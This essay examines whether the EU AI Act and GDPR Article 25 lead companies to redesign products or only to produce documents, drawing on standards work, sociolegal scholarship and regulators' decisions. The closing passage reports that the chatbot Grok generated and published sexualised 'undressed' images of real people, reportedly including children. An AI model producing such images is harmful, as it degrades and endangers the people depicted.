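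The remaining steps are almost entirely legal work. In the EU declaration of conformity, the provider states on its own responsibility that the system meets the Act, and a named person signs it. The provider then adds the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products from toys to lifts to declare that they comply with EU rules. For software the mark can be digital, and an engineer may have to place it in the interface. Finally, the provider registers the system in the EU database with a short description of its purpose, inputs and logic, and a copy of the declaration. The signature still has some practical effect, since a manager who must sign may want to see the test results first.

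Risk management and its tests are the part of the route most likely to make the vendor change the model, but even there much depends on how an assessor chooses to check compliance. Buscemi and colleagues broke the Act's requirements into individual checks and sorted them into controls and tests. Controls cover governance, documentation and organisational safeguards, while tests measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven checks for robustness and safety are tests, such as feeding the system extreme cases or attacking it, but all seven for human oversight are controls. For these, an assessor would confirm that a person can take over from the system, that supervisors can intervene and that the company has defined its oversight arrangements.

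Several of those controls involve examining the finished product, so they go beyond paperwork. But none tests whether a recruiter notices a bad ranking. An assessor could add such a test, and the mapping is only one research team's proposal, with no official status.

### Standards that arrived late, starting with process

A vendor that wants to know how much testing is enough would normally turn to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the Act. Companies may ignore the standards, but they must then work out and defend their own way of meeting the Act.

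The standards were due by August 2025, a date that was already unrealistic when Adam Leon Smith noted it in a newsletter. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these measures as exceptional and temporary. The two bodies gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group. They also decided to skip the final formal vote on any draft that does well in its public enquiry, the stage at which national members and other interested parties comment. They will leave those comments for the next edition, so companies may start with a text that still has known faults.

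The first standard to appear covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for "governance, life cycle control, documentation, and consistency" that helps companies show compliance with Article 17. In its request for the standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system itself. The vendor has a finished standard for organising its company, but the standards on risk, logging and other properties of the tool are still being prepared.

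The draft most relevant to design is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to public enquiry in May 2026. One clause covers a "hierarchy of risk control", which reflects safety engineers' preference for design over warnings. Another covers verifying that the provider has put its risk measures in place. The drafters also borrowed other parts from product safety, such as the "risk management file", a set of records that the provider must keep, which comes from the standard for medical devices.

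However, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and "does not specify acceptable risk levels." One vendor might tolerate no measurable difference in rank between two applicants who differ only in postcode, another might tolerate a difference of five places, and both could follow the standard. How much a vendor must redesign therefore depends on its own policy. The draft also allows document review to count as evidence for verification, alongside inspection and testing.

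Work on logging is further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18229-1*, was due to reach public enquiry by February 2025 but got there in May 2026, according to its catalogue entry, which gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission takes three months to list the standard, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have about three more months before the high-risk duties start. The risk management draft cites prEN 18229-1 under a title that includes logging, transparency and human oversight, but the catalogue describes only logging, so the drafters may have moved human oversight elsewhere.

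The sequence matters because software companies settle a product's main features long before launch. A vendor aiming for December 2027 can introduce the procedures of EN 18286 now, but must choose its model, inputs and interface before the standards for those choices are final. This delay alone could leave companies with more new documents than new designs for a time, even if they all mean well.

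Outsiders have also found it hard to follow how the standards are developed, even though the people who draft them have a large say in what the law means in practice. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The case that companies will produce symbols

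The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar shift in American civil rights law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) she argued that organisations get to define compliance for themselves when a law uses vague terms, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. Employers responded to the ban on discrimination by setting up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Outsiders could see these structures whether or not they affected hiring. Edelman did not consider all of them empty, but she argued that a company could gain legitimacy from a structure before anyone knew what it achieved.

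Edelman and several colleagues later analysed federal opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and *Working Law* (2016) set out her wider argument. Judges had increasingly treated the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, so companies' own idea of compliance had become part of the law. American judges drifted into this deference, whereas the AI Act deliberately creates a version of it through the presumption of conformity. But the Commission must review a standard before companies can rely on it, a safeguard that American employers' policies lacked.

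Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors of large organisations usually inspect the system for controlling the work rather than the work itself. This is cheaper and leaves a record, and organisations then rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. Staff may keep the audit separate from their real work, so that it changes nothing, or they may start spending their time on whatever auditors can count. For example, an engineer might stop testing unusual applicants because the procedure requires only the standard test set.

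Ari Waldman extended Edelman's argument to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021), the latter drawing on interviews inside technology companies. He argued that privacy offices, assessments and purchased compliance software often take the place of protection. According to Dewitte, Waldman considers the language of Article 25 of the GDPR so vague that it is meaningless, and complains that the article repeats duties found elsewhere and "has no identity of its own."

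Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good make a more technical objection in *The Trouble with Article 25 (and How to Fix It)* (2020). They criticise the gap between the article's general wording and the methods that privacy engineers had developed over decades. A controller can point to training and a policy as "measures" without considering any technique that would let it collect less data. The vagueness also hampers enforcement. In a passage Dewitte cites, they say large fines "would seem improper given the lack of clarity" about what the article requires. Unlike Waldman, they think the provision can be fixed if regulators tie it to engineering practice.

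### The case that open duties and documents work

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached nearly the opposite conclusion about vague law in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. The US Federal Trade Commission could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining them in advance, so companies could not be sure what would bring a penalty or a scandal. Privacy officers used this uncertainty to argue for staff, access to senior management and a say in product decisions. German officers had comparable influence under a different legal system. In France and Spain, where the rules emphasized formal requirements, officers did more narrow compliance work, as Edelman's work would suggest.

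On this account, a precise rule can weaken the person inside the company who wants a better design, because colleagues will stop once they have met it. Under an open duty, the privacy officer can always say that the authority might expect more. The argument holds only if companies have reason to fear the regulator. The researchers chose officers with strong reputations, which probably favours companies where the role worked. An officer's influence is also only a change in process. All the interviews took place before the GDPR applied.

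Dewitte defends Article 25, conceding that it repeats other provisions but arguing that it adds a duty to act at the design stage and to adjust the measures to the risk. Combined with the GDPR's accountability rules, which require controllers to demonstrate compliance, this duty gives authorities something to enforce. Dewitte considers the flexible wording "a feature, rather than a bug", since it can outlast any particular technology and authorities can make it more specific through guidance and decisions. That only works if authorities have enough staff and explain their reasoning. Dewitte thinks they often add the article to a list of breaches without showing what the controller failed to do at the design stage. Bygrave saw some value in the article but doubted that stiff penalties would follow.

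The file also makes inspection easier. Without documentation, an inspector would have to infer from the ranking tool's behaviour which inputs matter and why. Annex IV requires the vendor to state its design choices, the reasons for them and the trade-offs it made. She can check these statements and the declared accuracy figure against the running system. If the documentation and tests are not enough for her to judge the system, the Act allows her authority to demand the source code under certain conditions.

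ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work and helped draft EN 18286, makes a similar case. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it welcomes the standard for turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. Whether safeguards improve will depend on how often those processes are verified.

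### Predictions that evidence could contradict

Most of these scholars wrote about older laws, so applying their arguments to the AI Act is an extrapolation. Each argument still implies something researchers could observe.

| Scholars | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman | Companies add offices, policies and assessments sooner than they alter products, and authorities and courts accept these without checking that they work | Products change as quickly as paperwork; authorities penalise companies with complete files because their systems fail |
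| Power | Assessors examine management systems and records more often than running systems, and engineers work towards what the record needs | Assessors regularly test systems, and releases change as a result |
| Waldman | Article 25 adds little to decisions that authorities could have based on other provisions | Authorities rely on Article 25 to order a redesign that no other provision would support |
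| Rubinstein and Good | Controllers adopt few privacy engineering techniques unless regulators name them | Use of these techniques rises under the general duty alone |
| Bamberger and Mulligan | Under an open duty and a credible regulator, privacy officers gain enough influence to alter or stop products | Officers gain titles and staff, but cannot point to a product that they changed |
| Dewitte | Well-resourced authorities give Article 25 content by explaining what a controller should have done and when | Authorities with enough staff still list the article without explanation |

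Edelman's theory and Bamberger and Mulligan's both predict that the vendor will appoint a head of AI compliance. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would have to find out what happened the first time that person objected to a release. Similarly, a record of designs that changed after an impact assessment would be much more informative than a rise in the number of assessments, which fits both theories.

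Both theories can also be right, but about different companies. The officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied worked for companies with much to lose from a scandal. A small vendor that sells to employers under a name applicants never see has less reason to fear one, and may buy a set of templates instead.

### Two demonstration systems and 65 questions

*Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025), published in *Empirical Software Engineering*, is an early test of how much readers can learn about a system from its AI Act file. The researchers wanted to help small companies write the technical documentation at lower cost. They turned Annex IV, and the articles it refers to on risk management, transparency and human oversight, into a checklist of 65 questions, including 23 on risk management and 21 on the system's components and development. They worked from a text slightly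 earlier than the final Act, which would need six more questions.

No example files were available online when the researchers began, so they made their own. They took two demonstration systems, one for approving credit and one for predicting medical spending, from tutorials that IBM Research had published with its open-source fairness and explainability tools. Two of the researchers, neither of them a lawyer, drafted a file for each system from the tutorials and code.

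About half of the required information was missing from each draft. The tutorials covered data, algorithms and performance fairly well but had little or nothing on human oversight, risk management or monitoring after sale. This somewhat supports the Act's drafters, because even engineers working on fairness had not written down who would supervise the system or what could go wrong in use.

The researchers then used software to look for the gaps. ChatGPT-3.5 missed them and rated both drafts fully compliant. When asked for evidence of a risk management system, it cited explanation techniques and the algorithm's reliability. DoXpert, which retrieves the relevant paragraphs and then has ChatGPT-4 answer from them, correctly judged whether an item was missing 82% to 83% of the time. These models date from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to current tools.

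The researchers used DoXpert's reports to add the missing material. The credit file grew from 10 pages to 21. When the tool reported that the file had no assessment of human oversight, they added paragraphs describing several layers of it. Three legal experts then reviewed the finished files. By majority, they answered yes to 94% of the questions for the credit system and 82% for the medical one. Each expert spent half an hour to two hours on a file.

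The revisions that the paper describes only added text to the files. It reports no corresponding changes to the two systems, and the experts assessed the files without testing either system in use. People who know the law can therefore judge that a file has gone from half complete to almost complete while the system stays the same. Edelman and Power worried about this possibility, and it matters for hiring tools because the internal assessment relies heavily on the same kind of file. The study cannot show how often real companies would do this, because it involved two demonstration systems, nobody faced a penalty, and the questions were mostly about whether information was present.

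The three experts also disagreed with one another on 22% of the questions for the credit system and 32% for the medical one, although each question only needed a yes or no about a document in front of them. The least experienced expert may account for some of this. Even so, if specialists differ on whether a file contains an adequate answer, a vendor's engineers can't be confident that theirs does, and an authority would find it harder to penalise the vendor for a borderline case.

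A vendor with a real product that learns its file has no assessment of human oversight might ask its engineers to build an override and test it with recruiters, or it might ask someone to write the missing paragraphs. Writing the paragraphs takes much less work, and better writing tools will reduce that work further.

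## Privacy regulators' decisions: what they found and what they ordered

A vendor that fills gaps in its file only by writing new paragraphs risks having the authority reject them. Data protection authorities have been deciding cases under Article 25 of the GDPR since 2018. Their decisions describe what was wrong with a product or procedure, what the company had to pay and, in many cases, what it had to do next.

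Michelakaki and Barros Vale reviewed these decisions for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation. They searched material published before March 2023 in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), and found more than 150 decisions by regulators that mention Article 25. Their study covers the 92 cases they considered most important for their facts, reasoning or consequences, but its conclusion refers to "over 130" analysed cases, so it is a little unclear how many they studied closely. Because they selected cases for importance, the study cannot be used to estimate what share of cases led to a redesign.

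They argue that Article 25 is clear enough to enforce, and the number of fines supports this. However, many of the failures that authorities punished had little to do with a product. Hungary's authority fined an employer about €2,860 because it had no internal rules on using an absent employee's email account. Poland's authority reprimanded a waste management company after a list of addresses of people in quarantine reached outsiders. The company had trained its staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and encrypted its systems. The authority considered these measures too general because none dealt with an authorised employee leaving a printed list on a desk or photographing it. The obvious remedy in both cases is a change to internal procedures.

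### Whether a bad design is a breach before anyone is harmed

Authorities disagree about whether a company can break Article 25 before anything else has gone wrong. A Belgian laboratory let doctors look up test results on an unencrypted website. It upgraded the site after a complaint and pointed out that it had never detected an attack, but the Belgian authority still fined it €20,000. The Irish authority similarly reads the article as covering potential risks and possible harm.

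Austria's privacy regulator refused to act on a complaint that a public repository exposed a man's data, because he could not show that anyone had gained undue access. In Finland, a housing company asked its clients for health data without a legal basis, but the regulator only issued a warning because no one had supplied any.

Spain's data protection authority reached opposite conclusions on the same facts in a case about the recruitment agency Michael Page. A woman asked the agency for a copy of her data, and it demanded her identity document although she had written from the email address linked to her account. The Spanish authority first found the demand legitimate. The Portuguese and Berlin authorities objected that the agency was collecting more data than necessary and increasing the risk of identity theft. The Spanish authority then re-examined the case and fined the agency €300,000.

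For the employer that buys the applicant-ranking tool, this disagreement could determine whether an authority intervenes while the tool is still being prepared or only after it has ranked real people. A by-design duty loses much of its purpose in a country where the authority acts only after harm has occurred.

### Which measures authorities are willing to name

Most authorities are reluctant to say what measure would be adequate, and a case against TikTok shows the practical effect. In early 2021 Italy's authority, the Garante, decided that asking users their age and monitoring their behaviour could not keep young children off the platform. It ordered TikTok to introduce suitable barriers and, for the time being, to stop processing the data of users whose age it could not verify. The Garante did not explain what a valid age check would look like, so TikTok's engineers, who knew they had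 to change the product, had to guess what change would satisfy the authority.

Michelakaki and Barros Vale also write that authorities "do not shy away" from outlining some appropriate measures. This seems to contradict their main finding, but the two statements may concern different kinds of measures. Authorities are often quite specific about ordinary security. The Polish authority recommended two-factor authentication to the online retailer Morele.net, and told the Warsaw University of Technology that it should have added a random value when it scrambled stored passwords. But authorities seldom discuss newer privacy-enhancing technologies, and the study found only one exception, in Norway. Rubinstein and Good predicted that controllers would adopt few such technologies unless regulators named them. The decisions cannot confirm this prediction because they do not show how many controllers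 use the technologies.

Cost has rarely worked as a defence. Bologna's airport argued that encrypting whistleblowers' reports would be too expensive and that only a few technicians could see the reports. The Garante rejected both arguments and fined the airport €40,000.

Two decisions about exam software show engineers more clearly than most what regulators will accept. The Garante fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 for using a tool that recorded which other applications students had open, profiled their behaviour for signs of cheating, and kept the data for at least five years. Denmark's authority approved the choice of a different product by the IT University of Copenhagen, which had compared the products on the market and picked the least intrusive. That tool recorded only during the exam, left out search history, and stored encrypted recordings for 21 days. The Danish university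 met Article 25 mainly by choosing and configuring an existing product carefully, which an employer buying a ranking tool could also do.

### Counts since 2023

The law firm CMS keeps a database of published GDPR fines. Its *Numbers and Figures* (2026) reports 2,685 fines worth around €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026, compared with 2,245 fines a year earlier. These totals show that enforcement has continued, but they cover the whole regulation and are not an updated count of Article 25 cases. A case about a badly designed default could fall under any of the three categories with the most fines in CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2025* (2025), which are a missing legal basis, breaches of general principles and poor security.

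The Future of Privacy Forum's *New FPF Report*, a summary of the 2023 study, calls Article 25 a frequent source of some of the highest GDPR fines. Three Irish decisions against Meta include €580 million in fines specifically for breaches of Article 25, nearly a tenth of the total in CMS's database. One, from 2022, concerned Instagram. Children who switched to a business account had to display their contact details until Meta introduced an opt-out in 2019, and new business accounts were public by default. The Irish authority fined Meta €405 million, including €75 million for breaches of Article 25. The other two decisions deal with design more directly.

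### Meta: scraped phone numbers and a faulty token

Facebook used to let people find friends by typing in a phone number or email address. Outsiders abused the feature by submitting numbers in bulk and recording which profile each one matched. In April 2021, journalists reported that a dataset on about 533 million users was available online.

Meta argued that its limits on how many searches a user could make and its anti-scraping team were industry best practice. The Irish Data Protection Commission considered these measures ineffective and suggested alternatives, such as returning several near matches instead of the exact profile, and detecting automated searches. It also objected that people could find a user by phone number by default. Even a number added only for two-factor authentication became searchable, and the user could not opt out of this use entirely.

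The Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million, all of it under Article 25, reprimanded the company, and ordered it to take "a range of specified remedial actions" within a set time (*Data Protection Commission announces decision in Facebook “Data Scraping” Inquiry*, 2022). The objections concerned a search result and a default setting, which a new policy could not have fixed, so this order counts as an ordered design change. The order alone doesn't show what Meta's engineers did in response.

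Meta had a serious counterargument. It told a German court that preventing all scraping of public data was "fundamentally impossible" without undermining the platform's purpose of connecting people. The measures the Irish authority proposed suggest that Meta could have done more to limit scraping without preventing it entirely. In January 2023, in suits brought by users in Germany, a court in Heilbronn held that Article 25 gave a user no right to compensation, while a court in Stuttgart left that possibility open.

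The 2024 decision concerned a flaw in how three Facebook features worked together: a new video uploader introduced in July 2017, a birthday greeting tool, and "View As", which displayed a profile as another user would see it. When someone used all three together, the uploader generated a digital key, or token, with full access to that other user's account. An attacker could then repeat the process from that account. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024), attackers used scripts to do this between 14 and 28 September 2018 and gained access to about 29 million accounts, about three million of them in the EU and the wider European Economic Area.

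In *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €130 million for failing to build in adequate protection and €110 million because the tokens gave unnecessarily broad access by default. It fined Meta another €11 million for an incomplete breach notification and for failing to document the facts. About 96% of the total was for the design, although missing documents are easier to prove.

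The authority fined and reprimanded Meta but did not order it to change anything. Meta's security staff had noticed an unusual rise in video uploads in 2018 and removed the faulty functionality soon afterwards, six years before the decision. The attack prompted this clear design change. The fines may have made Meta and other companies more careful about later features, as the authority hoped, but the case provides no evidence of that.

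Both decisions found infringements of Article 25 without needing a finding under another provision on how the systems were built. This is some evidence against Waldman's view that the article has no identity of its own. The decisions do not fully meet the test set out earlier, because in the case about tokens the authority could probably have applied the GDPR's separate security rules, and it ordered no redesign.

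### Budapest Bank: an impact assessment that failed

Budapest Bank recorded all calls to its customer service line. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords, estimated each caller's emotional state, and listed customers by how dissatisfied or angry they seemed. Staff used the list to decide whom to call back. The bank did not tell customers about the analysis and had no technical means of letting them object.

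The bank's impact assessment concluded that the processing was high-risk, but CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice* reports that the assessment offered no substantive solutions. In its own summary, published as the European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Hungarian authority described the safeguards as measures "only on paper". According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR*, the authority also pointed out that the software predicted emotions poorly.

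This is similar to the memo about postcodes, because the bank had identified and documented a danger but left the system unchanged. The Hungarian authority compared the document with the system and fined the bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000 to €700,000), although Edelman's theory predicts that authorities will tend to accept such documents without checking whether they work.

The remedy is harder to classify, because the sources describe it differently. The authority's summary describes an order to stop processing customers' emotional state, which would withdraw one feature, and to continue the rest only if the bank made it lawful. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) describes a conditional ban, which would let the bank resume if it limited the data to what it needed, completed a valid impact assessment and identified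 a valid legal basis. The bank could meet the last two conditions largely with documents. In practice it would probably have needed to do more, because the authority, according to CMS, hinted that only informed and freely given consent could justify such analysis. A bank that asks for consent has to change the system's design so that it does not analyse the calls of customers who refuse.

The case also supports Dewitte's complaint about how authorities use Article 25. The Hungarian authority listed eleven provisions that the bank had broken, with the two paragraphs of Article 25 last. According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale's summary, the authority found that the bank had breached Article 25 by failing to weigh its interests against customers' rights and failing to inform customers. These failures overlap heavily with the other breaches.

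### Italy's delivery riders

In June and July 2021 the Garante decided two cases about companies that used algorithms to manage food delivery riders. The first was against Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary. The company's system rated riders, partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and the ratings affected who got work. The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to let riders obtain human intervention and contest automated decisions. Foodinho also had to check that its data was accurate and relevant, and prevent discriminatory effects of the rating system.

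The order requires Foodinho to check its algorithm for discrimination and to provide human intervention, the two kinds of design work that a hiring tool needs. The first duty is an ordered design change, because Foodinho must test the algorithm and change it if the test finds discrimination. Foodinho could meet the second by building a working appeal function, or by changing only its process, with an email address and a member of staff who answers it.

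According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, much of the problem in the Deliveroo case was in the software that office staff used. Deliveroo stored communications between customers and riders in two systems, and operators could easily move information from one to the other and combine it. Someone handling a single customer's complaint could see every order the customer had placed and access information about riders who had nothing to do with the complaint. Deliveroo could not explain why staff needed such wide access. The Garante fined it €2.5 million and gave it 60 days to comply with orders on data minimisation and data protection by design.

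An inspector could check this fix to access rights in minutes by logging in as an operator and trying to open another rider's file. Foodinho's duty to prevent discrimination was harder to verify, because that requires test data and a view on how much difference between groups is acceptable.

In August 2020, Norway's authority came closer to judging the substance of a ranking. The International Baccalaureate had cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and calculated grades partly from the past results of each student's school. The authority considered this unfair because the grades reflected the school as well as the student, and it announced that it intended to order the organisation to correct them. Using a school's past results is very similar to the postcode problem. However, an order to correct the grades would have fixed that year's results without necessarily changing the method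 for later years.

### Replika and ChatGPT: blocking first

The Garante has also restricted processing before finishing an investigation. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, which in effect withdrew the service in Italy. It was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people, and found that Replika did not verify users' ages even though Luka said the service excluded minors. The Garante later lifted the restriction, subject to conditions that included an age check at registration.

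In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million, partly under Article 25 of the GDPR, and ordered it to bring its processing into line with the regulation. Luka had added age verification to Replika because of an earlier order, but the authority's technical checks found that the new system was still deficient in several respects. Replika is therefore one of the few cases with public evidence about both the change and its quality.

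OpenAI went through a similar sequence faster. The Garante restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. In April the Garante listed the conditions for its return, and OpenAI restored access before the end of the month. It had added a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data for training, asked new users in Italy for their date of birth, and published more information about its processing. Only the form and the date-of-birth question changed what the service allowed or refused, and a child could still type in a false date.

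The order came directly before these changes and set many of their terms, so it is unusually clear that the order caused them. A company losing its users in a whole country has a strong reason to act quickly. CMS argues more generally that a temporary restriction can affect a business more than a fine.

The final decision, announced in December 2024, dealt less with the product. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over its legal basis for training, the information it gave users, an unreported data breach and the lack of age verification, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The campaign would have told Italians how to object to training, but would not have changed ChatGPT itself. OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then OpenAI had been running the service with the 2023 changes for almost three years, so the early order did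 more to change the product than the final decision.

### Snap's chatbot: a revised assessment closes the case

In 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app, which many teenagers use. That October the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks to users, particularly children, and warned that it might order Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK.

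Snap revised its impact assessment. In May 2024 the ICO closed the investigation without issuing a final enforcement notice. It was satisfied that Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and shown that it had appropriate mitigations in place.

Judging by the public outcome, the main thing that changed was Snap's assessment document. Some of the mitigations may also have altered the chatbot, and if so, it would be unfair to Snap to call this "document-only compliance". But the breach at issue was an inadequate assessment, so a better assessment was the natural remedy, and the ICO did not need to prove that My AI now behaved differently. The Hungarian authority had asked whether the safeguards in the bank's assessment existed in the system. The two cases show that the result of a review depends heavily on whether the authority asks if the assessment is adequate or if the safeguards it describes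 exist.

### Rite Aid: an order to delete the models

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 25, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses its power against unfair practices. In December 2023 it accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using face recognition recklessly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The system alerted staff when a customer seemed to match someone on a list of suspected shoplifters. It produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people. The FTC said that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy, had used poor-quality images, and had not trained staff properly or tracked how often the matches were wrong.

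Rite Aid agreed to an order that bans it for five years from using face recognition for security. It must also delete the images it collected and any models or algorithms built from them, and tell third parties that received them to do the same. If it later uses a similar biometric system, it must test for risks to customers and stop using the system if it cannot control those risks.

The five-year ban is a withdrawal, and the deletion order is stricter than an ordinary withdrawal because the company cannot switch the old system back on. But Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began, so the system, like Meta's tokens, was already gone when the authority announced its remedy. The testing conditions could affect design more, but only if Rite Aid or a successor uses the technology again.

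### Russmedia: checks before publication

Courts can also shape design by deciding what Article 25 requires. The EU's Court of Justice did so on 2 December 2025 in a case about Russmedia, which runs an online marketplace in Romania. An unknown person had posted an advertisement there with a woman's photographs and telephone number, falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

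The court held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the personal data in the advertisements. It must therefore use technical and organisational measures to identify advertisements with sensitive data before they appear, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures against the copying of such advertisements. The EU rules that limit the liability of hosting services do not exempt the marketplace from these duties.

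This design requirement is more concrete than those most authorities have been willing to set. A marketplace that publishes everything immediately and waits for complaints has to build a filter, an identity check and a way to hold back an advertisement. Removing an advertisement after publication is a poor substitute, since even a very fast response came too late for the woman. The same weakness matters in the investigations into sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, although the court did not rule on AI systems.

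The requirement can also reduce privacy, because a marketplace may have to collect identity documents from advertisers to protect the people who appear in advertisements. The Michael Page case shows that authorities can treat an unnecessary demand for such documents as a breach of Article 25. The judgment leaves marketplaces to find measures that satisfy both concerns. It only interprets the law, so later evidence is needed to show how well they do this in their products.

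### The remedies compared

The table classifies each remedy by what the authority ordered or accepted. It also shows whether the company changed its system before the decision, because such a change is not evidence that the order worked.

| Case | Order or result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, scraping (Ireland, 2022) | Fine, reprimand and order to take remedial actions | Design change ordered |
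| Meta, tokens (Ireland, 2024) | Fine and reprimand | Design change in 2018, before the decision |
| Budapest Bank (Hungary, 2022) | Stop analysing customers' emotions; continue the rest only if lawful | Withdrawal of a feature, with conditions that partly concern documents |
| Foodinho (Italy, 2021) | Provide human intervention; check data and prevent discrimination | Design and process changes ordered |
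| Deliveroo (Italy, 2021) | Carry out orders on data minimisation and design within 60 days | Design change ordered |
| TikTok (Italy, 2021) | Introduce age barriers; stop processing data of users of unverified age | Design change ordered, with partial withdrawal in the meantime |
| Replika (Italy, 2023 and 2025) | Restriction, conditional return, then fine and order to comply | Withdrawal, then a design change that the authority found deficient |
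| ChatGPT (Italy, 2023 and 2024) | Restriction and conditional return; later fine and information campaign | Withdrawal, then design changes and new documents; court annulled the fine |
| Snap's My AI (UK, 2024) | Case closed after a revised impact assessment | New document; effect on the product unclear |
| Rite Aid (US, 2023) | Five-year ban; delete images and models | Withdrawal, after the company had stopped using the system |

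These cases are too few and too unusual for the proportions to mean much, but they show that authorities can order design changes under fairly general duties. The Italian restrictions, which made a return to the market depend on design changes, had the clearest effects on a running product.

### Limits of decisions as evidence

Published decisions over-represent companies whose problems get noticed. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that many of the security cases began with a company reporting a breach, a complaint or a news story, and fewer with an authority's own inspection. CMS suspects that businesses dealing directly with consumers are investigated more often because people complain about them. When rejected applicants never hear of the software that ranked them, its vendor is less likely to appear in these decisions, even if its product is worse.

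Many cases are also not public. CMS compared its database with samples of the totals that authorities publish and concluded that the real number of fines is significantly higher than the database shows. Publication rules differ between countries, and in some, naming a company is a separate penalty. When an authority informally persuades a company to fix its product, there may be no decision to record, so the public record could understate the changes that regulators cause.

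Courts have overturned some of the regulators' fines. A Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine in March 2026 and, as CMS reports, sent the case back to the regulator. A Brussels court overturned a small fine under Article 25 because the authority had not justified it properly. That fine was against a local politician who had used residents' complaints to build a campaign mailing list. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025) notes that companies have appealed the country's highest fines "quite successfully", but gives no outcome for Budapest Bank, which received the highest. A court may overturn a fine for reasons unrelated to a product's design, so an annulled fine doesn't prove that the product was sound.

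Negotiated outcomes are harder to interpret. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the FTC's account of its face recognition system. Snap's exchange with the ICO ended without a final order. In such cases the published terms reflect what the company would accept as well as what the authority thought necessary, and a company usually finds it easier to offer a better assessment than to rebuild its product.

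Authorities also rarely publish a test of the system after the compliance deadline. A Belgian case shows why such a test would be useful. The federal finance ministry had required people to create a Microsoft account to read tax documents. When the authority's inspectors objected, the ministry offered temporary access either without an account or through an "anonymous" one. The inspectors tried both and found that the "anonymous" option still placed cookies on people's devices.

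Foodinho is another exception, because the Garante investigated it again. In November 2024, more than three years after its first order, the Garante fined the company a further €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 riders and again found inadequate safeguards against automated decisions. A researcher who counted remedies from the 2021 order alone would have missed this finding and recorded the system as redesigned.

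## Sexual deepfakes and the AI Act's duty to build in safeguards

Grok's safeguards were easier to check than Foodinho's, because any user could type in a request and see the result. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI and is built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X users were posting photographs of people and asking Grok to undress them. Grok often did so and published the edited images on X.

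AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child abuse images, said that Grok had also produced sexualised images of children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

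### What X changed, and what testers found

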